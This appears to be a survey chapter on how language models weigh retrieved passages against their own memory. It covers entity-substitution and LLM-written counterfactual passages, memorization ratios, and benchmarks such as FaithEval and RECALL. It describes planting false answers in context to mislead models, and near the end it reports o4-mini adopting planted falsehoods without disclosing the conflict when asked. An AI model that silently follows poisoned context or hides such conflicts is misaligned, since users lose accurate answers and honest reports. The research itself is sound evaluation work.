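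The same experiment also shows that the passages were partly redundant with each other. For the largest original model, three passages that the TracLLM method selected were enough to recover all the accuracy gained from the full context. Yet deleting those three removed only 44% of the gain, so the remaining passages evidently contained enough to answer many of the same questions.

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) address repeated context directly in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*. They imagine someone who asks the way to a café, hears "turn left" from two people and then "turn right" from a third, and turns left. They think an explanation should credit the first speaker and give almost no credit to the second, who added no information. Their scoring method, RISE, measures how much a passage tells us about the model's output once we know the rest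 of the context.

This prevents a claim from gaining importance just because somebody repeated it. But it also means that two exact duplicates both score zero, which Sengupta and colleagues prove as a corollary. Given the second speaker's directions, the first speaker's add nothing either, so by this measure nobody's advice explains the left turn, even though the person was following advice. From the zeros we can correctly conclude that we could delete either passage without loss, but not that we could delete both, or that the model used neither. A model's memory creates the same difficulty as a duplicate passage, and we can't remove it by editing the prompt.

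### An irrelevant passage is not a neutral baseline

Irrelevant passages often interfere with a model's use of its memory, although tests with random or off-topic passages assume they don't. Cheng and colleagues gave models questions they had already answered correctly, together with one to four irrelevant documents, and told them to combine the documents with their own knowledge. On one set of factual questions, GPT-4o replied "unknown" 50% of the time, Llama 3.1-70B 55% and Qwen 2-7B 81%. OpenAI's o1 did so only 6% of the time. When the models were told to write down their own knowledge first, the rate fell below 5% for all of them. The knowledge was therefore still available, but the documents had made the models less likely to use it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a figure of over 60% from this work, which applies to scientific questions, where the effect was stronger.

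Suppression of this kind can make a relevant passage look more useful than it is. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly with no passage, 35 with an irrelevant passage and 90 with a relevant one. The relevant passage seems to add 55 correct answers compared with the irrelevant one, but only 20 compared with no passage. The irrelevant passage must have made the model miss at least 35 questions that it could answer from memory. On those questions, the relevant passage may have supplied the answer, or it may just not have interfered with recall. Reporting both baselines at least shows the size of this effect.

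More recent models can lose even more. In a further experiment, *LiveBrowseComp* let six models search a fixed library of documents from which the researchers had removed all support for the right answers. The models' average accuracy was 26.1% without search and 6.2% with it. MiniMax M2.5, which did best without search, fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. Some of the remaining documents closely resembled relevant ones, so they may have misled the models as well as kept them from using what they knew.

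The paper concludes that the models mainly use search to confirm guesses from memory, noting that more than half of their search queries began with their own reasoning. But if the models had answered from memory alone, removing the documents would have left their scores at 26.1%. The results fit better with models that propose an answer from memory and give it only if a document seems to confirm it. Such an answer depends on the document even though it came from memory.

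Researchers now routinely study questions that a model answers correctly without documents but wrongly with them. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026), which tests multi-step scientific questions, calls this "parametric memory suppression" and counts how often it happens. The paper attributes some cases to misleading documents and others to an irrelevant document early in a chain of searches, which can lead a model to abandon a correct first idea. In both cases the documents clearly affected the answer, but a test that measured only improvements in accuracy would miss this effect.

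## How is a passage made to contradict what a model knows?

To test whether a model used a passage, researchers can keep the passage but change the answer it supports, since removing the passage would leave this unclear. They mainly either replace a name in a real passage or have a language model write a new passage supporting a different answer. When one group tried both methods on the same models, the models mostly kept their own answers when given the edited passages but mostly gave them up when given the newly written ones.

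### Replacing the answer in a real passage

The older method, entity substitution, comes from *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, by Longpre and colleagues. It has five steps:

1. Take a question and a passage that contains its answer. Use a program that recognizes names to check that the answer is a person, place, organization, date or number, and discard the question if it isn't.
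2. Record which of the five types the answer belongs to.
3. Draw a replacement.
4. Put the replacement wherever the original answer appears in the passage.
5. Ask the question again with the altered passage, and note whether the model gives the original answer, the substitute or something else.

In one example, the question is whom the US fought in World War I, and the passage states that the United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917. "Germany" is then replaced with "Taiwan" in the passage. The model still answered "Germany", which no longer appeared in the passage, so the answer almost certainly came from the model's memory.

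Step 3 can use different kinds of replacement. Longpre and colleagues usually drew one of the same type from the other answers in the same set of questions, such as one country for another. They also tried replacements of a different type, to see how a model handles nonsense, and replacements chosen by fame, measured by monthly Wikipedia views. Another variant uses a different name for the same person or thing, so it creates no conflict. The table shows how these choices change a sentence about who guards the gates of heaven. It also gives the results of a check in which Longpre and colleagues themselves read 80 to 100 examples of each kind and judged whether the new name fitted the grammar of the passage and whether a person looking for the answer would pick out the substitute.

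| Replacement | Guardian of the gates | Fits the grammar | Reader finds the intended answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Saint Peter | 98% | 91% |
| Same type | Mary Quant | 84% | 82% |
| Same type, chosen by fame | John Wayne | 98% | 87% |
| Different type | the United Nations | 16% | not measured |

With same-type replacements, the human reader missed the intended answer in 18% of cases, compared with 9% for the original passages. When a model fails to give the substitute in such a case, the cause may be a bad passage rather than a strong memory. The check also covered only grammar and the location of the answer, not whether the altered passage was believable, so a passage in which the fashion designer Mary Quant guards heaven would pass.

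### Calculating the memorization ratio

The memorization ratio leaves out answers that are neither the original nor the substitute, because they point to neither memory nor the passage. If *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of original answers after a swap and *p*<sub>s</sub> the share of substitutes, the ratio is:

*M* = *p*<sub>o</sub> / (*p*<sub>o</sub> + *p*<sub>s</sub>)

In one experiment by Longpre and colleagues, the model gave the original answer to 17% of the questions, the substitute to 47%, and some other answer to the remaining 36%. The ratio of original answers to original and substitute answers combined is 17/64, or about 27%. This ratio excludes the other answers, so it doesn't mean that the model adopted the passage's answer in 73% of cases. A model with 5% original answers, 14% substitutes and 81% other answers would have almost the same ratio, although the swap would have disrupted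 most of its answers.

Longpre and colleagues counted only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage. This ensures that the model could handle each question, but it is not a closed-book test, so the model may not have known some of the answers without the passage. Including those questions would lower the ratio.

### How much the first models relied on memory

Longpre and colleagues tested T5, a family of Google language models, after training it further on one of two question sets. Natural Questions pairs questions people typed into Google with Wikipedia passages, and NewsQA contains questions about news articles. After a swap, the model trained on Natural Questions gave the original answer up to 20% of the time and rarely gave the substitute more than half the time. The model trained on NewsQA gave the original answer up to 75% of the time, and it gave the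 substitute much less often than the first model did.

These high figures come mostly from questions used in the model's further training, or from new questions with the same answers. For one model trained on Natural Questions, the memorization ratio was 29.5% on the training questions and 27.1% on new questions whose answers also occurred in training, but 1.5% on new questions with new answers. So the memory that competed with the passage came largely from the question set. Researchers at the time trained a model on thousands of questions of the same kind before testing it, so these results don't show how often a current general-purpose model would ignore a passage.

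The ratio rose steeply with model size. It was below 15% for a model with 60 million weights and at least 50% for one with 11 billion, both on training questions and on new questions with familiar answers. A larger model can store more answers, which would explain the rise, though other explanations became plausible later.

The quality of the training passages also mattered. A search program ranked passages for each question, and Longpre and colleagues trained some models on lower-ranked passages, which contained the answer less often. Those models had higher memorization ratios. A likely reason is that a model can't learn to copy an answer from a passage that lacks it, so training rewards it for storing the answer in its weights. When the training passages always contained the answer, the ratio was very low.

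Two results suggest that the choice of replacement affects the ratio. On questions like those in training, the model adopted a famous person's name more often than an obscure one. When the original answer was a date or a number and the replacement was a name, the model gave the original answer at least 83% of the time. A model asked for a year has good reason not to copy "the United Nations" from the passage, but the ratio still counts the original answer as reliance on memory.

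The altered passage could affect the model even when its answer stayed the same. Longpre and colleagues compared the model's confidence before and after the swap in cases where it kept its original answer. It was more confident with the original passage in 62% to 76% of these cases, depending on the question set. We would expect about half if the swap made no difference.

Finally, they tried to train the habit away by adding altered passages to the training set, equal to about a quarter of its original size, with the substitutes marked as the right answers. The ratio fell from 29.5% to 2.6% on training questions and from 27.1% to 1.9% on new questions with familiar answers. Accuracy on unaltered passages also rose, from 32.9% to 40.0% on new questions with new answers and from 21.4% to 25.8% on NewsQA, which the model had not trained on. This suggests that the model learned more than how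 to handle this kind of edit, which it might have done because the training and test passages were altered in the same way. On the training questions, accuracy fell from 70.9% to 64.9%, as we would expect if the model had partly stopped reciting answers.

### Better retrieval lowers the ratio

Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, suspected that the earlier figures reflected an unrealistic setting, in which the model saw one passage per question. Most systems at the time gave a model many passages, because the first often lacks the answer. Chen and colleagues repeated the swap test with a T5-based system that could take up to 100 passages, and replaced the answer in all of them.

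When the system trained and answered with 100 passages instead of one, its memorization ratio on Natural Questions fell from 14.1% to 3.6%. The single passage contained the answer to 48.5% of the questions, while at least one of the 100 passages contained it for 88.7%. Longpre and colleagues had reported a ratio of 27% on a different version of the same question set. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the ratio fell from 34.8% with one passage to 8.5% with 100.

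Training seems to have made the difference on Natural Questions, not the number of passages in the test. A system trained with 100 passages and tested with one had a ratio of 1.5%. The passages nearly always contained the answer during training, so the system learned to take its answers from the text. On TriviaQA, the same change raised the ratio to 13.3%, so the number of passages at test time may matter more for those questions.

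A system can have a low memorization ratio without understanding its passages. Chen and colleagues also made passages contradict the original answer without offering another one. For the question of when the Buffalo Bills last won their division, they changed a sentence so that the 1995 Bills "did not win" it. Even when they negated every sentence containing the answer, the system with 100 passages still gave the original answer 71% of the time. Changing the verb to "might win" or "will win" had even less effect. Chen and colleagues conclude that the system picks out an answer of the right kind and largely ignores what the sentence states about it. This is consistent with the low memorization ratio, but the negation test alone can't establish it, because the original answer is still in the passage and the system may also have memorized it.

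### Having a model write the passage

Even after a name is replaced, the rest of the passage may still point to the original answer. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) therefore had a language model write the opposing passage from scratch. Their method begins with the memory of the model under test.

In one method, researchers first ask the model a question without giving it any reference text, and have it give both an answer and supporting background. For example, when asked who the chief scientist of Google DeepMind is, the model may answer "Demis Hassabis" and describe how he founded and led the company. The researchers then choose a different answer of the same type, such as Jeff Dean, and have ChatGPT write a passage supporting it.

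A separate program, trained to detect whether one text implies another, first tests whether each passage supports its answer. Its results matched Xie and colleagues' own judgments on 99% of 200 examples. They then show the model the background it wrote and ask the question again. They drop the question if the answer changes, because the model had no settled answer for a passage to contradict. On PopQA, a set of 14,267 questions about people, places and works, GPT-4 changed its answer in 3.9% of these cases and a smaller open model, Vicuna-33B, in 16.6%.

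After the checks, 9,544 of the 14,267 questions remained for GPT-4 and 3,787 for Vicuna-33B. The results therefore cover only questions on which the model's answer was stable and the opposing passage was convincing, and this set differs between models.

Some of the opposing passages were true. Xie and colleagues kept questions that the model had answered wrongly, since a wrong answer is also in its memory, and used the correct answer in the opposing passage. For example, one model named Martin Ransohoff as the producer of the film *The Cardinal*, and the opposing passage correctly named Otto Preminger.

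### Why coherent passages reversed the result

Xie and colleagues also applied entity substitution to the same models. They took the background that a model had written, replaced the answer with a random name of the same type, and instructed the model to answer from the altered text. The models often gave their original answers anyway, especially the three commercial ones, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. Longpre and colleagues had found the same with much smaller models.

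With the written passages, the models usually adopted the rival answer. When two such passages were the only context for a PopQA question, the memorization ratio was 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4 and 15.8% for PaLM 2. Xie and colleagues also read 50 cases in which a model kept its own answer. In 34 of them they blamed the test item, for example because the passage was ambiguous or the question concerned common sense that no passage could plausibly overturn.

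In one of their edited passages, substitution left clues to the original answer. The passage reads "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", and the question asks for the capital of the USA. ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." The edit changed the name of the city, but "USA" and "Washington Monument" both still point to Washington. A careful reader would suspect a mistake and might well give the same answer. A passage written from scratch avoids this problem because the writer can choose details that fit the rival answer. One such passage makes Néma the capital of the Kingdom of France and supports this with a royal palace, the seat of government and a listing on an official website.

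Xie and colleagues favor coherence as the explanation, and their example makes it a natural one, but the written and edited passages differed in other ways too. The written passages had passed a check that they supported the rival answer, and the researchers describe no such check for the edited ones. The written passages also argued for an answer that was sometimes true, while the edited ones contained a random name. Any of these differences could make a model more willing to change its answer.

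Within the same family of models, Xie and colleagues found that larger models kept their own answers more often when the passages were edited, and they suspect that larger models are more sensitive to incoherent text. If so, the earlier finding that the memorization ratio rises with size may partly reflect better reading. *Cited but Unused* (2026) has some direct evidence for this. It describes replies that contain the altered value from the passage, the value the model remembers and an objection that the source seems wrong. No model with fewer than 7 billion weights gave such a reply, and a 7-billion-weight model gave one, but they made up a quarter of the records for the 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5-14B. We can't tell whether the T5 models of 2021 detected similar problems, since they gave only short answers.

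The comparison shows at least that a memorization ratio depends on the type of passage as well as the model. GPT-4 would have seemed too reluctant to accept what a passage said if it had been tested only with edited passages, and too ready to accept it if tested only with written ones. Lai and Huang changed only the prompt and found that the instructions matter too.

### When some passages support the model's answer

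A search program often returns documents that disagree with one another. Xie and colleagues imitated this by combining passages for and against the model's answer. For one passage on each side, they used the model's own background text and a written opposing passage. For larger sets, they added passages from Wikipedia and more written ones. The memorization ratios on PopQA were:

| Passages for the model's answer | Passages against it | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 |
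|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.7% | 8.9% | 15.8% |
| 1 | 1 | 43.0% | 65.4% | 56.8% |
| 2 | 2 | 63.3% | 75.4% | 53.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 86.2% | 91.0% | 69.9% |

Xie and colleagues call this a strong confirmation bias, a tendency of the models to favor evidence that supports the answers they already give. The GPT-4 figures fit that description, but ChatGPT gave the opposing answer more often than its own when it had one passage on each side. It leaned toward its own answer only when it had two on each side.

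"Memorization ratio" is also a misleading name when a passage supports the model's answer, because the model may have taken the answer from that passage. Adding agreeing context therefore brings back the uncertainty that the swap was meant to remove. A model with no memorized answer that chose at random between two equally good passages would have a ratio of 50%, so only a departure from 50% could reveal an influence of memory, and only if the passages are equally good.

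The ratios in the table may partly reflect the order of the passages. PaLM 2's ratio was 38.6% when the supporting passage came first and 72.2% when the opposing one did, so it tended to follow whichever came last. GPT-4's ratio barely changed with the order. Length also mattered, but mainly for the opposing passage. With one full passage on each side, ChatGPT chose the opposing answer 56.7% of the time. When Xie and colleagues cut the opposing passage down to the bare answer, this fell to 18.8%. When they cut down the supporting passage instead, ChatGPT chose its own answer about as often as before, 43.9% of the time compared with 42.7%. A bare assertion was apparently enough to support an answer the model already had, but not to overturn it. This asymmetry is better evidence that the model used its memory than the ratios are, because the shortened supporting passage gave it almost no other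 reason to choose its own answer.

Chen and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with edited passages. On average, about 17 of the 100 passages for a Natural Questions item mentioned the answer. When they replaced the answer in a random half of these, their system gave the original answer 52% of the time and the substitute 25%. On TriviaQA the figures were 59% and 15%. They conclude that the system uses memory to break ties between passages.

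The edits themselves may account for some of the difference, since a random substitute can clash with the rest of its passage. When Chen and colleagues used more realistic substitutes, such as an answer from an older version of Wikipedia or one that fitted another reading of the question, the system favored the original answer less. The choice of passages to change also mattered. Altering a random quarter of the relevant passages changed the system's answer in about 8% of cases, while altering the quarter that the search program or the system itself weighted most heavily changed it in about 30%.

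### Current methods and current models

Researchers still use simple substitution because a program can easily apply it to any number of passages. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) was made this way and is intended for training models to follow their context. According to its documentation, pronouns and abbreviations referring to the old name stay unchanged, so a passage may give a woman's name and continue with "he". The documentation also lists implausible substitutions, such as a city outside the United States in the phrase "born in [City], Illinois".

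*COFFEQA* (2026) has a language model rewrite a real passage so that it clearly supports a new answer, changing only the old answer and any wording that depends on it grammatically. This should fix the pronouns but would not fix the sentence about London, because the Washington Monument does not depend grammatically on the name of the capital, and the model's instructions are to leave such details alone.

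True details left in an altered passage can lower a model's accuracy even if the passage doesn't contradict itself. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced a growing share of the names, dates and numbers in Wikipedia introductions with invented ones. They followed rules that kept each document consistent, so that events stayed in order and parts still added up to their totals. The models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, became less accurate as the share approached half, then partly recovered as it approached 100%. The researchers attribute the dip to partly altered documents making unfamiliar statements about familiar people and places.

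In *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (November 2026), Luo, Rath and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen 3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro on several kinds of opposing passage. They used passages by Xie and colleagues, passages from the FaithEval benchmark that contradict common sense or widely accepted facts, and their own new passages about health, psychology and economics. They kept only questions that every model answered correctly in at least 80% of attempts without a passage, so every model knew the answers.

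To make the new passages, they chose the most believable wrong option from a difficult multiple-choice question and had a language model argue for it, without telling the model whether the option was right. A second model turned the argument into an encyclopedia-style article with references. One question describes a young man with a stab wound to the chest. The right treatment is to drain fluid from around the heart, but the false article recommends draining the space around the lungs. The patient's windpipe is in its normal position and his breath sounds are normal, which both count against that treatment. An edited passage would have left these details to contradict it, but the article explains that both can happen in such an emergency.

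The models adopted the passage's answer in most cases for every set except FaithEval, where they adopted it least often. They adopted it more often with the new passages than with those by Xie and colleagues, and most often with the psychology passages. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answers more often than the other three models. The way a passage is made therefore still affects models far stronger than those of 2023, and even they often give up an answer they know when the argument against it is good enough.

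The comparison does not isolate the effect of how the passages were constructed, because each set of passages came with its own questions. People may be less sure of facts in psychology than of the facts in FaithEval, and the same could be true of models. The samples were also small, with 25 or 50 questions drawn from each source before the check for known items.

In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues gave the models practical tasks, such as using a false article to update a hospital protocol, and had the same five models rate each article's plausibility from 0 (impossible) to 3 (already true). The models pointed out the conflict in nearly all cases with the least plausible articles and in about 25% with the most plausible. Part of this relationship is expected, since a model that recognizes a claim as false will both rate it low and point out the conflict. The result still suggests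 that a test with obvious falsehoods will overestimate how often a model resists a false document in practice.

Real documents differ from all of these passages. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, collected 5,490 pairs of a claim from a fact-checking site and a passage, most of them found by web search. About half of the retrieved passages took no clear position on the claim or gave too little evidence to settle it. They compared these pairs with two artificial sets, the collection by Xie and colleagues and CounterFact, which consists of short template sentences. In CounterFact, 97% of the passages that supported their claim conflicted with the memory of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Such conflicts were much less common among the real passages. Hagström and colleagues also found that models appeared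 to use context more when the passages were artificial than when they were retrieved, and that models sometimes moved away from the position of an artificial passage but seldom from that of a real one.

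## If a model rejects a false passage, did it fail to read it?

Rejecting a false passage doesn't show whether the model read it. If a passage gives Lyon as the capital of France, a model that answers "Lyon" has used the passage, but one that answers "Paris" may have ignored it, or may have processed the claim and answered from memory anyway. We can call the second case *disbelief*, meaning only that the claim affected the model but the answer still came from memory.

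If a model that ignores the false passage answers "Paris" with probability 0.98, and a model that reads and disbelieves it gives that answer with probability 0.95, the likelihood ratio is about 0.97, the same as for a right answer with an agreeing passage. So if a model resists false claims, a swap test is no better than a test with agreeing passages at showing whether it read the passage.

### Same passages, different instructions

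Lai and Huang show in *FutureBench* that a model's refusal to adopt a false answer often has little to do with its ability to read. They took 3,629 questions about dated news events and had Gemini 3 Flash write three passages of similar length for each. One supports the right answer, one supports a false answer without mentioning the right one, and one contains neither answer. They also tested each model closed-book.

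They then changed only the instructions. An "own judgment" prompt let the models decide which source to believe when the passage contradicted their knowledge. A "checking" prompt told them to check the passage but treat it as the primary basis for the answer, and to abstain if it was unreliable. The table shows how often each model gave the planted answer when given the false passage. The older events date from January 2020 to April 2024, before the models' training cutoffs, and the newer ones from November 2024 to April 2026, after the cutoffs.

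| Model | Older events, own judgment | Older events, checking | Newer events, own judgment | Newer events, checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 80.5% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.0% | 91.2% |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 94.1% | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 93.4% | 89.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 88.8% | 76.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not tested | not tested | 71.6% | 60.9% |

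For example, without a passage, o4-mini correctly answered that Joe Biden had nominated Xavier Becerra as health secretary in December 2020. When given a passage that named Julian Castro instead, it still answered Becerra under the own-judgment prompt but switched to Castro under the checking prompt.

Under the own-judgment prompt, o4-mini gave a response other than the planted answer to 1,207 of 1,825 older questions. Under the checking prompt, with the same questions and passages, it gave the planted answer to 976 of those 1,207. It must have been able to find the planted answer in these cases, so an inability to find it can explain at most the remaining 231, or 19%. For the 976, the instructions had changed the model's *deference*, its readiness to give the passage's answer instead of its own.

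The change was also largely reversible. In 707 of the 976 cases, o4-mini's first answer had been correct. When Lai and Huang used another prompt that warned that the passage might be deliberately misleading and gave priority to the model's own knowledge, o4-mini answered correctly in 611 of those cases. GPT-5.1 did so in 546 of 552 similar cases.

But a model that can read a passage may not have used it. Under the own-judgment prompt, it could answer from memory alone, and the checking prompt could then make it use the passage. Adoption would rise just as much if the model read the passage under both prompts and only changed which source it followed.

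The results on newer events don't show whether a model that rejects a false passage has read it. The models had few of the answers in memory, and under the own-judgment prompt they adopted between 71.6% and 94.1% of the planted ones, so that prompt doesn't generally stop models from reading. But the gap-filler, the imaginary model that reads only when its memory fails, would also adopt planted answers here, and so would a disbelieving reader with no remembered answer that conflicts with the false one.

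A model that abstains hasn't necessarily recognized a false claim. On the newer events, the checking prompt made Claude stop giving 247 planted answers, and 243 of these became abstentions. But with true passages, it also abstained on 290 questions it had previously answered correctly. The prompt seems to have made Claude more cautious about passages in general.

On the older events, the same prompt cut GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because the model abstained. Sometimes a model abstained when given the true passage but gave the planted answer when given the false one. GPT-5.1 did this on 186 of the 958 questions it had answered correctly with both passages under the own-judgment prompt.

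The checking prompt combines a request to check with a rule about which source comes first, so Lai and Huang also tried the rule alone on the 902 newest questions. Adoption by o4-mini rose from 82.3% to 97.3% with the rule alone, and was 95.6% with the full checking prompt. Adoption by Llama 4 Maverick rose from 90.7% to 96.7% with the rule alone, but was 79.2% with the full prompt. The rule apparently accounts for o4-mini's increase, while the request to check had a larger effect on Llama. The prompts also differ in wording, so these comparisons don't exactly isolate each instruction's effect.

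### Benchmarks that reward opposite answers

Researchers disagree about what a good model should do with a false passage. Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025), in *FaithEval*, reward models for following it. Their benchmark has about 4,900 items in three parts:

- In the unanswerable part (2,400 items), a language model has removed the evidence for the answer from a passage, and the right response is "unknown". One passage describes how people in Dallas commuted in 2015, but the question is about 2009.
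- In the inconsistent part (1,500 items), the context contains an original passage and an altered one that supports a different answer. The right response is "conflict". In one item, the tiger in *Life of Pi* is called Richard Parker in one document and William Shakespeare in another.
- In the counterfactual part (1,000 items), a passage supports a false answer to a school science question, for example that a branch floats because wood is magnetic. The right response is the false answer.

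All the prompts tell the model to use only the information in the context. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the science questions correctly without a passage, but gave the answer in the counterfactual passage only 47.5% of the time. People found the intended answer in 95% of a sample, so the passages were not especially hard to understand. GPT-4o often failed to follow the instruction, but its score doesn't show how often it overlooked the false claim and how often it rejected it.

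The inconsistent part is a better test of reading. A model that correctly answers "conflict" has probably registered the altered passage, whether it compared it with the original or with its own memory. Models in the GPT-4 series averaged 89.35% on this part, and the small Phi-3 models 5.8%. A model that always answered "conflict" would also score well, so Ming and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same instruction with ordinary passages. Its accuracy fell only from 85% to 83%, so it wasn't reporting conflicts indiscriminately.

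A result on this benchmark therefore depends on which parts the researchers used. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on a model for legal and other professional work, used 3,900 items from the unanswerable and inconsistent parts. It left out the counterfactual part, so its result can't show how the model responds to a false passage on its own.

Other recent datasets also treat the passage's answer as the right one. *Faithfulness-QA* labels the substitute answer "faithful_answer". Zhang and colleagues test each question with and without sufficient context, and they count a counterfactual passage as sufficient.

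An older benchmark rewards the opposite behavior. In *RECALL* (2023), Liu, Huang and colleagues had ChatGPT add errors to descriptions of historical events and scientific terms, then asked models to choose between the true answer and the planted one. On the event questions, Llama 2 13B chose the true answer 96.6% of the time with the correct text, 62.2% with no text and 12.8% with the false text. Of the questions it had answered correctly with no text, it got 84.9% wrong with the false text.

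That last figure overstates how much knowledge the model gave up, because guessing between two options is right half the time. If Llama 2 knew a share *k* of the answers and guessed the rest, then *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 = 0.622, which makes *k* about 0.24. On that assumption, about 61% of its right answers without a text were lucky guesses. On those questions it had no knowledge that contradicted the text, so following the text was reasonable.

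A model that always repeated the passage would score perfectly on the counterfactual part of FaithEval and get every altered answer in RECALL wrong, yet both results would be equally good evidence that it had read the passages. Luo and colleagues found that current models resist FaithEval's false answers, which counts as a fault in FaithEval but would count as a strength in RECALL.

### Testing reading and belief separately

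A more direct approach is to test whether a model can find a passage's claim without having to present it as true. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) uses the same conflicts between passage and memory in several tasks. In one example, the model's answer from memory is that a boulder from an asteroid made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. A plausible false passage attributes them to Mars's gravity, and an implausible one to a dance party held by a witch. The tasks include copying the sentence that answers the question, answering only from the passage, answering only from memory, and giving both answers.

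Conflict made little difference when models only had to copy a sentence. A model that copies a sentence about the witch's party can hardly have taken it from memory, so it can evidently find the claim. But when the models had to answer from the passage in their own words, every model did worse if the passage contradicted its memory. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about 31 percentage points less accurate with implausible passages than with agreeing ones. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked only at cases where the model had copied correctly. However, the copying was a separate run, so it shows that the model could read the passage but not that it used the passage when answering.

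In the memory-only task, GPT-5.2 was supposed to ignore the passages. It gave its remembered answer 89.2% of the time when the passages agreed with it, 71.8% when they contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when they contradicted it plausibly. A model can't ignore implausible passages more often than plausible ones without first processing what they claim. If GPT-5.2 had simply skipped some of the passages, it would have kept its answer each time, but it should have skipped both kinds of contradiction about equally often. Skipping can therefore explain kept answers in at most about 34% of cases. The other 38 percentage points with implausible passages must be due to their content, as we would expect if the model read them and didn't believe them.

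This argument applies to the answers as a group, not to any single one. It also assumes that the two kinds of passage were equally easy to read, which may not be quite true because a language model rewrote the implausible ones. Even so, varying how believable a false claim is can reveal disbelief that an ordinary swap test would miss.

### Telling the model which source to trust

The simplest way to resolve an ambiguous rejection is to tell the model which source to follow. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* tested five models on 100 questions, each paired with a one-sentence document containing a false answer. When told to use only the document, the models followed it almost every time. When told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, they followed it less often: 6.1% of the time for GPT-5.5, 7.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 11.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash,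 50.6% for Llama 4 Maverick and 70.8% for DeepSeek V3.

GPT-5.5 could evidently read the sentences it later didn't follow. But telling a model not to use a document also gives it a reason to ignore the document, so in the run where the model keeps its own answer, this remedy can't show whether it disbelieved the document or didn't read it. The results for Llama and DeepSeek are easier to interpret, because both were often influenced by a document they had been told not to use.

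The form of the conversation can matter even without such an instruction. In a larger test with 450 questions, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 98.4% of the time when it came directly before the question. The rate fell to 84.0% (94.6% for obscure subjects and 71.0% for famous ones) when the model had already answered in an earlier turn and the user then presented the sentence as a new source that disagreed. When a single message only reminded GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer, the rate was 98.2%. Two researchers who set up the conversation differently could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model and the same false sentences.

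Just allowing a model to use its own knowledge may have little effect. The Qwen and Llama models in *Don't Pick a Winner* had this permission, but when the context contained a wrong fact, they answered only 8.2% and 12.0% of their known items correctly. Qwen usually copied the wrong fact, while Llama abstained 68.2% of the time. Llama's abstentions would not count as adopting the wrong fact, but they show that the context affected its responses, because it had answered the same questions without the context. The paper's solution is to have the model write down what it knows before it looks for an answer in the context.

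### Asking for one answer from each source

If a model gives two answers, one from the passage and one from memory, nobody has to decide in advance which should take priority. In *DisentQA*, Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) trained T5 models to give both answers, using questions from Natural Questions. The table shows the four kinds of training example for a question about which country borders both Belarus and Romania.

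| Passage | Number of examples | Answer from the passage | Answer from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85,540 | Ukraine | Ukraine |
| Ukraine replaced with Brazil | 30,653 | Brazil | Ukraine |
| Empty | 85,540 | Unanswerable | Ukraine |
| Random | 85,540 | Unanswerable | Ukraine |

With altered passages, the largest model gave the substitute as its passage answer 84.9% of the time, compared with 66.8% for a model trained in the ordinary way to give one answer. The largest model's two answers matched in only 18.5% of these cases. All four kinds of training example were needed, because when training left out the altered passages, or the empty and random ones, the models' two answers matched more than 90% of the time.

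A reply that gives "Brazil" from the passage and "Ukraine" from memory shows that the model read the claim and still had a different answer available, which a single answer can't show. But the labels on the two answers are not always reliable. An answer from memory should not depend on the passage, yet the model's memory answer was right 31.1% of the time with an empty passage, 44.7% with an altered one and 74.9% with the original. Training accounts for part of the last figure, because the two answers always matched in training when the passage was unaltered.

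Memory can also affect the answer a model labels as coming from the passage. Neeman and colleagues changed one passage so that Ben Savage starred in *Pirates of the Caribbean*, and the model gave Johnny Depp as both its passage answer and its memory answer. With the original passages, the two answers matched 93.6% of the time, and matching answers don't show which source the model used any better than a single answer does.

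### Asking the model to report the conflict

A model can also show that it read a false passage by pointing out the conflict. Luo and colleagues asked five models for a short justification with each multiple-choice answer, and had another model judge whether the justification mentioned the conflict. About a third of the responses did. Every model was more likely to keep its own answer when it mentioned the conflict. If a model keeps its answer and explicitly objects to the passage, that is good evidence that it disbelieved the passage. Sometimes models mentioned the conflict but still adopted the passage's answer, most noticeably Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen 3.6-27B.

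When the justification doesn't mention a conflict, we learn much less about whether the model read the passage. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek V4 Pro noted the conflict considerably more often in their written reasoning than in the justification, so someone who saw only the justification would have missed cases where the model had noticed the false claim. Claude Sonnet 5 noted the conflict more often in the justification than in its reasoning.

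A model may not report a conflict between a passage and what it knows, even when asked directly. Lai and Huang picked 31 cases in which o4-mini had answered correctly both without a passage and under the own-judgment prompt, but had adopted the planted false answer under the checking prompt. They asked it to state what it knew, assess whether the passage agreed, and then answer. It adopted the false answer in 27 cases, and its replies did not mention its earlier answer or any conflict.

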